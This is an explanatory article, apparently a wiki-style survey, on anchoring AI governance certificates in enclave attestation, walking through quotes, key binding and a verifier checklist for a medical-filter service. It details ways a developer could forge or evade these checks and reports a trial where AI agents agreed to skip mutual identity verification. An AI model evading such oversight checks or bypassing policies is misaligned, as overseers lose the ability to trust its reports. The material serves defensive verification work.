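# Trusted execution enclaves as the root of trust for AI governance certificates

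## What are enclaves, attestation and governance certificates?

A governance certificate is a signed statement about an AI system, for example that the system passed an audit or that a filter checked an answer before the user saw it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs code the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. Researchers have proposed using enclaves to sign governance certificates. If the chip's maker vouches for the enclave, someone who distrusts the AI developer may still have a reason to believe the certificate.

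The need arises because outsiders can rarely inspect the machines. Suppose a developer serves a medical advice model over the internet. A regulator has approved one version of the model and one version of a filter, F, which blocks answers that recommend dangerous doses. The developer promises that every answer passes through F and attaches a certificate saying so to each one. Neither the regulator nor a hospital that buys the service can inspect the server. To save money, the developer could swap in a smaller model or switch the filter off at busy hours, and most answers would look much the same.

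*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running AI on devices close to the user, describes server-side logs as "self-certifying" because the organisation that writes the log also controls the system that could change it. A certificate that the developer signs with a key on its own server has the same weakness.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore be used to identify a file. If the developer publishes the hash of filter version F, anyone with a copy of the program can recompute the hash and check whether the copy is F. The hash doesn't show how well F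 catches dangerous doses.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, since nobody can feasibly compute the private key from it. Anyone who obtains the private key can impersonate the owner, so where it is stored matters a great deal.

To sign a message, the owner combines the private key with the message's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, because any later change makes the check fail. The signature does not show that the message is true. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, acknowledges this limit. Each record has a field for what it covers and does not cover, but the field is the producer's own assertion, protected against tampering but not against a malicious producer. Likewise, a medical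 developer with its own signing key can sign "F checked this answer" for an answer that F never saw.

A public key does not show who owns it. In the narrow cryptographic sense, a certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Another party may certify the signer's key in the same way, and so on up to a key that the checker accepts without further proof. That last key belongs to the root of trust, the component or authority that the checker assumes is trustworthy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs such a chain for its enclaves, with certificates that expire three hours after issue.

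### What an enclave isolates, and from whom

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a running program needs its data in readable form. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read that data in memory. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use, that is, while a program is processing it, by computing in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

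The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains the mechanism. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload. The workload computes on the decrypted data inside the enclave, and the processor encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. The keys stay in hardware, where even the most privileged software cannot reach them. This shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. The base still includes the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave, but no longer includes the host's operating system, hypervisor or boot firmware.

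ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker. Enclaves are meant to stop other customers on the same machine and, above all, a malicious administrator. Hardware vendors explicitly exclude protection against attackers with physical access to the server and anyone in the supply chain who can copy the keys stored in the chip. The first exclusion matters in the medical example because a developer that owns its server has physical access to it, unlike one that rents a cloud server. ANSSI does not consider the technology secure enough to withstand a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and researchers have regularly circumvented the protections over ten years. The host can also switch an enclave off at any time and see the program it starts with, which the host loads unencrypted.

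Enclaves differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single process. The programmer splits an application, putting the sensitive part in the enclave and leaving the rest outside to handle the disk and network through narrow, checked channels. The filter in the medical example might suit this well, since a reviewer would have little code to read. Splitting an existing application is hard, though, and the frameworks that pack a whole application into an SGX enclave lose the advantage of small size. ANSSI also mentions that SGX performs poorly on workloads that need a lot of memory and doesn't support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models.

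These problems led vendors to develop the confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are both of this type. Existing software runs without changes, and each virtual machine gets its own memory encryption key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware measures for regulation and treaties, describes TDX as more relevant to governance than SGX because TDX can in principle isolate a whole training machine. The drawback is a much larger trusted computing base. A regulator who wants to rely on filter F inside a confidential virtual machine must also assess the operating system around it.

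AWS offers a third design, the Nitro enclave. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes it as a separate, tightly constrained virtual machine that a customer creates from a rented server. It has no permanent storage, interactive login or external network. Its only connection is a local one to the server it came from, and even that server's root user cannot get in. It works with processors from different makers. But AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the Nitro Hypervisor, which is AWS's own software, produces the signed report on what the enclave contains. This may be acceptable to the medical regulator, who is worried about the developer, because AWS is a third party. Somebody who distrusts AWS gains much less, because AWS both hosts the enclave and vouches for its contents.

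### From measurement to verified quote

Isolation alone does not prove to someone else that a program is running in an enclave. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, illustrates this with a colleague in the audience. Bursell does not trust the colleague, so he asks him to run a program in an enclave. The colleague says he has done so, but Bursell has no more reason to believe this than he had to trust him in the first place. Remote attestation replaces the colleague's word with evidence from the hardware.

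Attestation starts with a measurement, which is a hash of the code and initial state that the host loads into the enclave. Some platforms take several measurements. AWS lists six for a Nitro enclave, including one each for the whole image file, the kernel and the application, so a verifier can require a specific application but allow it to run on different servers.

The platform then writes the measurement into a report, along with details such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with an attestation key certified by the chip maker or cloud provider. Vendors variously call the signed report a quote, an attestation report or an attestation document. It can also include a short piece of data chosen by the enclave, such as a session key for setting up an encrypted connection or the public half of an enclave key. An enclave key is a key pair that the enclave generates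 internally and can later use to sign certificates.

Finally, the verifier checks the quote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes three checks. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement must match a reference value (the measurement the verifier expects for approved code), and the nonce must be fresh. A nonce is a random number that the verifier sends with its request, and finding it in the quote shows that the platform made the quote after the request and did not replay an old one.

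Skipping one of these checks can make the others meaningless. ANSSI points out that a valid signature by itself shows only that some enclave produced the report. For example, an AWS Nitro enclave in debug mode still produces an attestation document, but its measurements are all zeros, which a verifier who checked only the signature could miss.

The measurement covers only what the host loaded at the start. More memory pages can be added later without appearing in the quote. The usual remedy is a chain in which the measured code checks the next program, for instance by its signature, before starting it. In the medical example, the measured start-up code would have to refuse every filter except F. Otherwise, the developer could replace F without changing the measurement.

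*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles that perform these jobs. It is an informational document, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet protocols. In the medical service, the roles are as follows.

| Role | Task | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence, here the quote | The server with the filter in its enclave |
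| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The chip maker, by certifying the attestation key |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds and publishes filter version F |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a policy and issues a result | An attestation service, or the regulator's own software |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator or the hospital |

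Separating the verifier from the relying party is useful because a hospital is unlikely to have staff who can appraise firmware versions. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to divide the work. In the passport model, the developer's server sends its quote to a verifier and shows the result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the quote and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. One organisation can also hold both roles, as a regulator probably would. In loose usage, "verifier" means anyone who checks a quote and its accompanying certificate.

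### What people mean by a governance certificate

Enclaves and quotes have fairly settled definitions, but "governance certificate" has no standard one. In an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Hillier claims that no published standard issues a cryptographically anchored, reproducible monthly record of how an organisation governs its AI agents. The claim is narrow, and Hillier has an interest in it because the draft proposes such a record. The best-known existing certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, covers something quite different. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this standard specifies a management system for AI, with requirements on leadership, risk assessment, performance evaluation and so on. In the example used throughout the book, a company called TechMed uses its certificate to meet a German distributor's contractual demand for "governance maturity".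 The certificate is not signed by a chip and does not concern any particular AI answer.

"Attestation" is just as ambiguous. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word both for technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or transparency and for companies' documents on the approved uses of their models. A buyer who hears that a model is "attested" should ask what statement was signed and who or what signed it.

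Proposals for signed certificates about AI systems mostly certify one of three things: a result, an event or a history.

A result certificate records that a system passed an audit or test. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes a digitally signed certificate that contains the hash of an audit package, so neither the certifying authority nor the operator can later deny the conditions of the authorisation. The certificate can stop being valid after a serious incident or a change in the model's behaviour. For the medical service, a result certificate might record that filter F caught a required share of dangerous answers on the regulator's test set, but it would not show whether F is running today.

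An event certificate covers one answer or one action, as in the running example. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines a hardware-backed version that ties each output to the input, the model weights and the enclave configuration. It found academic work on the idea but no vendor selling it. The closest commercial features were Anthropic's and Google's signatures on a model's intermediate reasoning, which do not cover the complete path from question to answer. For AI agents, *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes an "action certificate" that records the decision, the terms of any review and the evidence needed to replay it.

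A history certificate describes where a model came from. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would sign measurements of the computation in a training run. A regulator could compare these measurements with a legal reporting threshold. Bursell outlines a longer chain, in which the model is trained in an enclave, the resulting certificate is embedded in the system that serves the model, and that system also runs in an enclave. A user could then trace an answer back to the original data sets.

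These certificates depend on one another. Proof that F checked an answer is of little use without evidence that F works, and a good test score for F doesn't help if the developer can switch F off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar structure for treaties between states. A state would have to verify that a rival's models and outputs were produced as declared, and separately verify the evaluation results. Security features built into AI chips are one of six layers proposed for this, but according to the paper, that layer still faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers.

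Some certificates in this literature do not rely on an enclave. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a formal policy condition into polynomial constraints and uses a short cryptographic proof to show that an agent's action satisfies them. The verifier does not need to trust the agent or repeat the computation. However, someone must first write the policy as a formal condition, which is easier for "the dose is below this limit" than for "this is sound medical advice".

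*Separating Intelligence from Inference* uses a different kind of hardware, a trusted platform module (TPM), which is a security component that holds a signing key. The TPM signs a record containing hashes of the query, the response and the list of model weights. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM relies on another component to supply such values. Its signature therefore ties the record to a device, but the record's accuracy depends on the software that filled it in.

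In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) use the term "governance certificates" for the output of ordinary software. Their system decides whether to allow, review or deny an action proposed by a company's AI agent. Each certificate lists the decision, the evidence for it and the changes that would have altered it. In one example, the system allows an action, but would send it to a human reviewer if the minimal supporting evidence were missing and deny it if secret data were going to an outside destination. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues assume that "conventional platform security" protects the cryptographic keys, and they don't test what happens if those keys are compromised. They treat the certificate as explanatory evidence, "not a bearer token". Presenting one doesn't give an agent permission to act, because authorisation must stay bound to the live request, the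 policy in force, the agent's identity and the audit record.

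## What does an enclave's public key prove?

Suppose the medical developer runs filter F in an enclave, and a program in the same enclave signs the statement "F checked this answer". Before relying on the signature, the regulator needs a reason to believe that the key pair belongs to this enclave and that the developer doesn't have the private key. The usual solution is to put the public key into the quote.

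### Binding the key to the code

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes the construction for Intel's SGX. Each time the enclave starts, its code generates a new key pair. It hashes the public key and passes the hash to the processor, which writes it into a report next to the enclave's measurement. A separate enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, then signs the report with the attestation key. The code never saves the private key to disk, because a new one takes little computation to generate and a stored key is more exposed.

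In symbols, the enclave generates a private key sk and a public key pk, and the platform computes

σ = Sign(ak, m ‖ H(pk) ‖ v ‖ n)

The quote consists of the signature σ and the four values that it covers. The enclave sends pk along with it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| ak | Private half of the attestation key | Sits in the developer's server; the chip maker has certified its public half |
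| m | Measurement of the code and initial state | Identifies the program that contains F and the signing code |
| H(pk) | Hash of the enclave's public key | Ties the key to that program |
| v | Versions of the firmware and other platform components | Lets the regulator refuse a server with outdated firmware |
| n | Nonce | The random number that the regulator sent with its request |
| ‖ | Joins values end to end | |

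Platforms arrange these values differently. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the field that the enclave can fill freely holds 64 bytes, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). That is too short for many public keys, which is one reason to use a hash. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the company's Contrast software hashes the nonce and public key together and stores the result in this field. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* shows that Nitro enclaves have separate optional fields for a public key, a nonce and other data, each holding up to 1,024 bytes.

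TDX produces a quote in two steps. According to Intel's specification (2025), Intel software called the TDX module first writes a report containing the virtual machine's measurements, the module's own measurements and a value that the virtual machine supplies, "typically" a public key. The quoting enclave then checks that the report is intact and signs the quote. Intel's guide to setting up TDX includes the check on v in attestation, because a genuine processor with an old security hole would otherwise pass.

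*Citadel* (2023), a research design, reverses the order. Its security monitor, a small trusted program beneath the operating system, derives the enclave's key pair from the enclave's measurement and a secret the monitor holds, then signs the measurement and public key together. The enclave's code therefore cannot supply the wrong key, but the monitor can compute every enclave's private key.

Once a quote includes pk, the enclave can sign any number of later statements without requesting another quote from the hardware. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a system that lets regulators monitor AI agents, uses one quote to certify the key, and each record of an agent's actions then needs only one ordinary signature. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fresh quote for every answer and reports about a tenth of a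 second per quote.

### The five premises

Later, the program signs a certificate c recording that F checked a particular answer. The regulator checks this signature with pk, checks that the hash of pk matches the one in the quote, and checks the quote itself. If all three checks pass, the regulator may conclude that a program with measurement m, in an enclave on a genuine processor, signed c after doing whatever that program does before signing. This conclusion rests on five premises.

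1. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, or find a second input with the same hash.
2. The attestation key exists only in genuine hardware.
3. The hardware isolates the enclave, so nobody outside can read sk or alter the running code.
4. The code with measurement m keeps sk inside the enclave and signs only what it has checked.
5. The verifier holds the right reference value for m.

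By premise 1, whoever signed c had sk, and whoever signed the quote had ak. By premise 2, the quote came from genuine hardware, so some enclave with measurement m requested that the quote include H(pk). By premises 3 and 4, sk never left that enclave, so the enclave's own code signed c, and only after the check. By premise 5, this check is the one the regulator approved.

A genuine quote containing H(pk) isn't enough by itself, because an enclave can put anything in the free field. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can start their own enclaves and obtain quotes containing arbitrary data. The medical developer could generate a key pair on a laptop, write a small enclave program that accepts the public key, and get a valid quote containing the key's hash. A regulator could detect this only by comparing m with the reference value.

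Premises 2 and 3 fail in different ways. Someone who obtains ak can write quotes for enclaves that never existed, with any measurement they like. If isolation fails, the quote is true, but an attacker who has read sk can sign false certificates with it. *Sanctorum* (2018), a design for a security monitor, states that a measurement authenticates an enclave only if the hardware and the monitor keep the enclave intact afterwards. The regulator would not detect either failure, because every check would still pass.

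Premise 4 is a claim about software, so the regulator can test it by reading the source code. It can check, for example, whether the program saves its key. An SGX enclave can store data outside itself by "sealing" it, or encrypting it with a key derived from a secret in the chip. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) describes two sealing policies. The stricter one lets only an enclave with the same measurement open the data, while the looser one also allows other enclaves signed by the same party. If the medical developer signs its own enclaves and seals sk under the looser policy, it can write a second enclave that decrypts sk and exports it, and the quote will still show the approved m.

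The regulator should also check what the program will sign. A program might keep sk secret and still sign any text that the host sends it. Its certificates would then be no stronger evidence than the developer's own signature.

Premise 5 requires a link between the reviewed source code and the hash in the quote. If the source is public, the verifier can compute the hash independently, as Jin and colleagues expect users to do. Otherwise the verifier must rely on someone else for the hash, and it becomes important to know who vouches for each premise.

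A quote also proves less as it ages. A hospital that receives the regulator's quote a month later didn't choose the nonce, so the nonce doesn't show the hospital that the quote is recent. The old quote also still verifies if sk has leaked since. Both parties therefore have reason to request a new quote periodically, even while the enclave keeps running.

### What the key does not prove

Even if all five premises hold, the certificate doesn't show that the filter or the model is safe. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and a quote for an image with a back door will contain that image's correct hash. Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a guardrail ran on an agent's answer. They tried it with several guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, which caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in their test examples.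 A user could therefore have a valid proof that the guardrail ran on an answer it wrongly let through. Jin and colleagues also warn that a malicious developer can study a public guardrail and learn to get around it, and they say that nobody should advertise the proof as proof of safety.

The key also doesn't show who operates the machine. TDX quotes include a field called MROWNER, but the Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes it as storage for a software-defined identifier, which a verifier has to interpret. AMD's design comes closer to recording a responsible party. According to AMD's slides on attestation, the owner of a virtual machine can sign a block containing the expected measurement, and the firmware compares this measurement with the actual one at launch. The signature identifies who approved the image, but someone else may run the server.

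Nitro is a partial exception. According to AWS, two of its measurements are hashes of the parent server's identifier and of the access role assigned to that server. The role's full name includes an AWS account number, so a verifier who knows the name can check that the enclave belongs to the expected account. This check still relies on AWS's own statement about its customer. None of these fields shows where the machine is, which has led to a separate family of attacks.

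The key also doesn't show what other machines the developer is running. Any number of machines can run the same program and produce quotes with the same m. Each will have its own pk, but no quote contains a count of the others. The developer could also run ten ordinary servers without F alongside one approved enclave. A hospital that requires a certificate for each answer would notice answers from the ordinary servers, because they would arrive without one, but a regulator could not use the enclave to check that the developer offers no unfiltered service anywhere.

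Gregor and colleagues show that an attacker who controls the host can do harm with extra copies of approved code, even when the verifier checks every measurement. The approved program in their example is a Python interpreter, whose behavior depends on the files and settings it receives. The measurement covers the interpreter but not those files, so the attacker's instance produced the expected quote and received secrets meant for the real application. Their remedy makes each enclave a singleton, so that an attacker cannot reuse an approved one, and extends attestation to the file system and the secrets supplied to the enclave. The remedy slowed real applications by 1.03% to 13.2%. It doesn't help the regulator with the ten ordinary servers, which never request attestation.

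### Measuring at launch and while running

The Python example depends on when measurement stops. On SEV-SNP, the firmware builds the launch measurement page by page. AMD's slides give the rule, slightly simplified, as

L ← H(L ‖ page ‖ metadata)

For each page of memory loaded into the virtual machine, the firmware hashes the running value L together with the page and its description, and the result becomes the new L. The value of L after the last page is m. Changing any page or the order of the pages changes m, but nothing that happens after launch affects it.

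TDX has a launch register of this kind, MRTD, and four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software inside the virtual machine can add a new item x to a runtime register by the same method, R ← H(R ‖ x). According to the kernel documentation, writing to a register always extends it. A program therefore cannot restore an earlier value to hide something it has already recorded.

According to a description of TDX attestation on Linaro's mailing list, MRTD covers the initial contents, including the firmware image, while the runtime registers mainly record items such as the operating system's kernel, its start-up options and its initial file system. A verifier whose reference value covers only MRTD may therefore confirm the firmware but nothing about the operating system, so for TDX, m in the formula should stand for all five registers. With Contrast on SEV-SNP, the launch measurement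 itself covers the kernel, its start-up options and the initial file system.

AWS also offers attestation for ordinary virtual servers through a virtual security module, NitroTPM. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* says that its two registers for early start-up code always hold constant values, so that AWS can update this code safely. A verifier therefore can't use them to tell which version of the code ran.

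A runtime register also records only what a program adds to it. For each user request, KNOX, which runs on TDX, determines which operations the agent may request from the operating system and installs filters that block the rest. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote doesn't directly show that the filters were in place. Hashing the installed filters into a runtime register would close this gap, but they leave that for future work. Even then, the verifier would rely on premise 4, because the code that does the hashing has to record the filters accurately.

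Developers usually load model weights after the enclave launches. The host can see the initial image, so the owner of a secret has to send it in after attestation succeeds, as Gregor and colleagues point out. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret from a cloud provider will therefore load them after attestation, and the measurement m will be the same whichever model it loads.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a framework for managing the identities of AI agents, states that TDX and SEV-SNP allow attestation of the entire virtual machine, including the model weights, but this is true only if the weights are in the launch image or the measured code hashes them when they arrive. In KNOX, each record of a model's output includes a hash of the weights. The verifier compares it with the hash of the model that the developer claims to run, so the weights can stay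 secret. The hash is useful only if the program computes it from the same file that it then runs, which is premise 4.

The certificate also needs a hash of the model's standing instructions. Without one, the medical developer could add an instruction to recommend its own drugs whenever possible, and the certificate would look the same because F, the weights and m would not have changed. In Jin and colleagues' system, the whole agent, including its instructions, is a secret input that enters after measurement. This protects the developer's work, but an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. They suggest accepting only text, not executable code, from the developer at this stage.

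### Platform identity and capability attestation

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that evidence about the platform is not enough for an AI agent that uses tools and acts on other systems. A hospital might know exactly which program runs on which kind of processor, but not whether the agent can open patient records or send email. They call for "capability attestation", evidence of which tools an agent may use, which data it may see and what limits apply to it. One proposal they discuss puts these facts into signed credentials, which another system can check before accepting a request from the agent.

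Such a credential shows what somebody permitted an agent to do, not what the agent can do. Kurtz and Krawiecka report a trial by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues that illustrates the difference. Two agents had a policy of verifying each other's identity, but in one run the agents' language models treated the policy as negotiable, and the agents agreed that only one of them would be checked. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary deterministic software outside the model should enforce such rules. In terms of the five premises, this means putting the rule in the measured code rather than in the prompt.

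Platform and capability aren't entirely separate, because if the measured code contains a gate that every action must pass through, the verifier can also learn something about the agent's abilities from the quote. KNOX has such a gate, which compares each proposed action with a list drawn up for the user's request and blocks anything that doesn't match. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest a simpler version, which they label speculative. An agent would receive a fixed set of tools at the start, and the enclave's initial measurement would include them. One quote would then show that the agent had only these tools for the whole session.

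A gate limits what an agent can do, but knowing those limits isn't enough to predict what the agent will do within them. Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish attestation of the "substrate", meaning the code and hardware, from attestation of behaviour. They argue that attesting the substrate also attests behaviour when the code is fixed and deterministic, but not for agents, whose course of action nobody can specify in advance. Their claim about fixed code is too strong, since such code can contain bugs that only an unusual input reveals. Randomness is also probably not the main difficulty with agents. A model that always gave the same answer to the same input would still be unpredictable in practice, because nobody can work out from its weights how it will respond to every situation.

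Measured tools may also be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the composition problem. In the medical service, a reviewer could reasonably approve one tool that reads patient records and another that sends email, but an agent with both could send the records to a stranger.

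## How is a governance certificate tied to an enclave key?

A quote ties a public key to a program, but the developer must still tie the statement "F checked this answer" to that key or directly to the quote. Published designs do this in six main ways, which differ mostly in who makes the final signature and how often the hardware must take part.

| Pattern | What the hash covers | Who signs | What the verifier checks |
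|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh quote | The claim itself, such as a question and its answer | The platform, once per claim | The quote and the claim's hash inside it |
| Certified enclave key | The enclave's public key | The platform signs one quote, then the enclave signs each certificate | The quote once, then one signature per certificate |
| Certificate authority | The enclave's public key | The authority signs a certificate for the key, then the enclave signs each statement | The authority's certificate and the enclave's signature |
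| Key broker | A public key to which the broker can encrypt a secret | The platform signs a quote for the broker, then the enclave signs with the key it receives | The signature and the broker's rules for releasing keys |
| Countersignature | The audited program and the audit's findings | The auditor, then the enclave | Both signatures and the quote for the enclave's key |
| Action record | The outcome of an agent's action, with a nonce | The agent's software signs the record, and the platform signs the quote | The record, the quote and the hash that links them |

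None of these designs is an adopted standard for AI certificates, and most come from preprints or from companies with a product to sell.

### A fresh quote for every answer

The simplest pattern does without an enclave key. The enclave hashes the claim, puts the hash into the quote's free field and asks the platform to sign. In Jin and colleagues' guardrail system, the hash is

d = H(x, r)

where x is the user's question and r is the response. Besides the usual checks on the quote, the user recomputes d. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, links the hash of an input to the hash of an output in the same way.

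Jin and colleagues tested their system 210 times by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a random byte of the quote, or the response, and the checks caught every change. This shows that the software performs its checks correctly, but they didn't test attacks on the enclave itself.

Their design allows the hash to leave out x. A medical service shouldn't leave it out, because the developer could then attach a certified "Yes, that dose is safe" to a different question. Even with x included, a hospital that asks the same question twice could receive the first answer and its quote again, so the quote should also contain a nonce from the hospital.

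### One quote, many certificates

With a certified enclave key, the platform signs a single quote containing H(pk), and the enclave signs each certificate with sk. For the medical service, a certificate could have these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | "F checked this answer and allowed it", or "F blocked it" |
| Question | Hash of the question and the hospital's nonce |
| Answer | Hash of the answer and the same nonce |
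| Filter | Hash of F and its settings |
| Model | Hash of the weights |
| Instructions | Hash of the model's standing instructions |
| Number and time | A serial number and the time of signing |
| Key | H(pk), so that the verifier can find the right quote |
| Signature | The enclave's signature, made with sk, over all the other fields |

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a similar list for TPM-signed certificates, adding the version of the software that runs the model and the quantization level (how coarsely the device rounds the weights). The medical certificate could also include the quantization level, since a developer might save money by rounding the approved model more coarsely after hashing it.

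The nonce in the hashes also helps keep patients' questions private. Without it, someone who suspects that a patient asked about a particular drug could hash the likely question and compare the result with the recorded hash. A long random nonce prevents this as long as outsiders don't learn it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the model weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in every signed record. It states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about those values, but this is too strong for short or predictable text hashed without a secret nonce.

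The verifier then works through the following checks. The last column gives the false certificate that would pass if the verifier skipped that check.

| | Check | What would get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The quote's signature leads back to the chip maker's root key | A quote that the developer wrote on a laptop, with the approved m and a public key of its own |
| 2 | The platform's firmware is current and debug mode is off | A certificate signed with a key that the developer read out of a genuine but unpatched enclave |
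| 3 | m matches the reference value | A certificate from a genuine enclave whose program signs anything the developer types |
| 4 | The quote contains the verifier's nonce | A certificate signed with a key that has leaked, backed by a quote from before the leak |
| 5 | H(pk) matches the hash in the quote | A certificate signed on the developer's laptop, shown next to somebody else's genuine quote |
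| 6 | The certificate's signature is valid under pk | A real certificate in which the developer has changed "blocked" to "allowed" |
| 7 | The statement is that F allowed the answer | An unaltered certificate recording that F blocked the answer, which the developer sent anyway |
| 8 | The answer's hash matches the answer received | The certificate for a harmless answer, attached to a dangerous one |
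| 9 | The question's hash matches the question sent | A certified "yes" to an easier question that the developer gave the enclave instead |
| 10 | Both hashes contain the nonce from this request | Last year's answer to the same question, from before a change in the recommended dose |
| 11 | The filter, weights and instructions are on the approved list | A certificate for a cheaper model, or for one with instructions to recommend the developer's own drugs |

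The verifier can do checks 1 to 5 once and keep pk until it wants a newer quote. The remaining checks apply to every answer and are easy to get wrong. For example, an auditor who followed the five verification steps in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* would compare the response's hash but not the query's, and so would miss the swap in row 9.

The main advantage of a certified key is speed. Suppose the service gives 1,000 answers. Jin and colleagues measured about 98 milliseconds per quote, so producing a fresh quote for each answer would take about 98 seconds, and the verifier would need another 5 seconds to check them all. With a certified key, the platform produces only one quote, and the enclave makes 1,000 ordinary signatures. McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, puts the time to check an Ed25519 signature, a common type, at tens of microseconds.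 At 50 microseconds each, the verifier could check all 1,000 in 0.05 seconds, and the enclave would take no longer to make them.

The difference hardly matters for a single user, because the answers in Jin and colleagues' trial already took more than two seconds to generate. Fresh quotes also have a security advantage because they leave no long-lived signing key in the enclave's memory. An attacker who reads such a key, sk, once can sign false certificates on any computer until verifiers stop accepting pk.

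As a compromise, the enclave can put one hash for a whole batch of answers into a quote. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing the answers in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. One quote containing the root covers all 1,000 answers, and each hospital needs only about ten extra hashes to check that its answer is among them. However, nobody gets a certificate until the batch is complete.

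### Certificate authorities and key brokers

Few hospitals have software that can read a TDX quote, but nearly all can check an X.509 certificate, the format websites use to prove their identity in encrypted connections (TLS). A certificate authority can therefore check the quote on the hospital's behalf and issue an X.509 certificate for pk. When the hospital connects, the server proves it holds sk, and the hospital's software checks the authority's signature as it would for any website. This is one form of attested TLS. Other forms send the quote to the client, and some are open to relay attacks.

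DigiCert, a company that sells website certificates, demonstrated this pattern in 2026. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* shows the log of a deployment. A confidential virtual machine generates a quote and submits it to Rekor, a public log. The system then writes hashes from the attestation into the certificate field that normally holds a website's address, and DigiCert issues a certificate valid for 90 days. A key broker then releases the key that decrypts the model inside the enclave.

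Trzupek's slides don't explain how DigiCert checks that the certified key pair came from inside the virtual machine. That check is essential because measurements aren't secret. If an authority copied the right measurement into a certificate but accepted a public key from the developer's laptop, every later check by the hospital would pass. The authority therefore has to confirm that the quote contains H(pk), the hash of the public key, before it signs.

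DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) presents the company as a neutral party that checks evidence in place of the cloud operator. In June, DigiCert (2026) announced that it "will provide" such verification for systems hosted by Google Cloud. This could help a hospital that doesn't want to rely on the cloud operator's own claims, but the hospital must then trust DigiCert's judgement. The hospital also learns only that the enclave passed the check on the day DigiCert issued the certificate, which could be almost three months ago.

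A key broker holds a secret instead of issuing a certificate. It checks an enclave's quote and releases the secret only if the measurement is on its approved list. If the secret is a signing key, a valid signature shows that an approved enclave received the key, provided that neither the broker nor anyone else has used a copy. The same key can be used after restarts and on many machines, so the hospital doesn't have to check a new quote each time. But anyone who steals the key from one machine can forge certificates for all of them.

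If the secret is a decryption key for the model, the developer can't run the model outside approved code. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this arrangement for a company that licenses a model to a customer but doesn't want the customer to copy it. The customer stores the encrypted weights, and the broker, which runs in an enclave, sends the key only to an approved program with approved start-up options.

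Confidential AI had to create a separate identity for each program because its attestation quotes cover a whole server as it was at launch, and the programs that need keys start later. Two programs on one server therefore have the same attestation, and a broker that checked only launch measurements would give either program the other's secrets. In the medical example, an unapproved program could obtain the model key by running on the same server as F.

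Withholding a key can also be dangerous. DigiCert's white paper describes an MRI scanner that compares its diagnostic model with the regulator-cleared version before every use and refuses to run the model if they differ. Trzupek warns that a sudden shutdown while a patient is in the scanner could itself be a safety hazard. He suggests checking the model at start-up and when the broker releases the key, and defining a safe fallback. With this approach, a hospital may finish a scan on a machine that would no longer pass the check.

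### Auditors' signatures and action records

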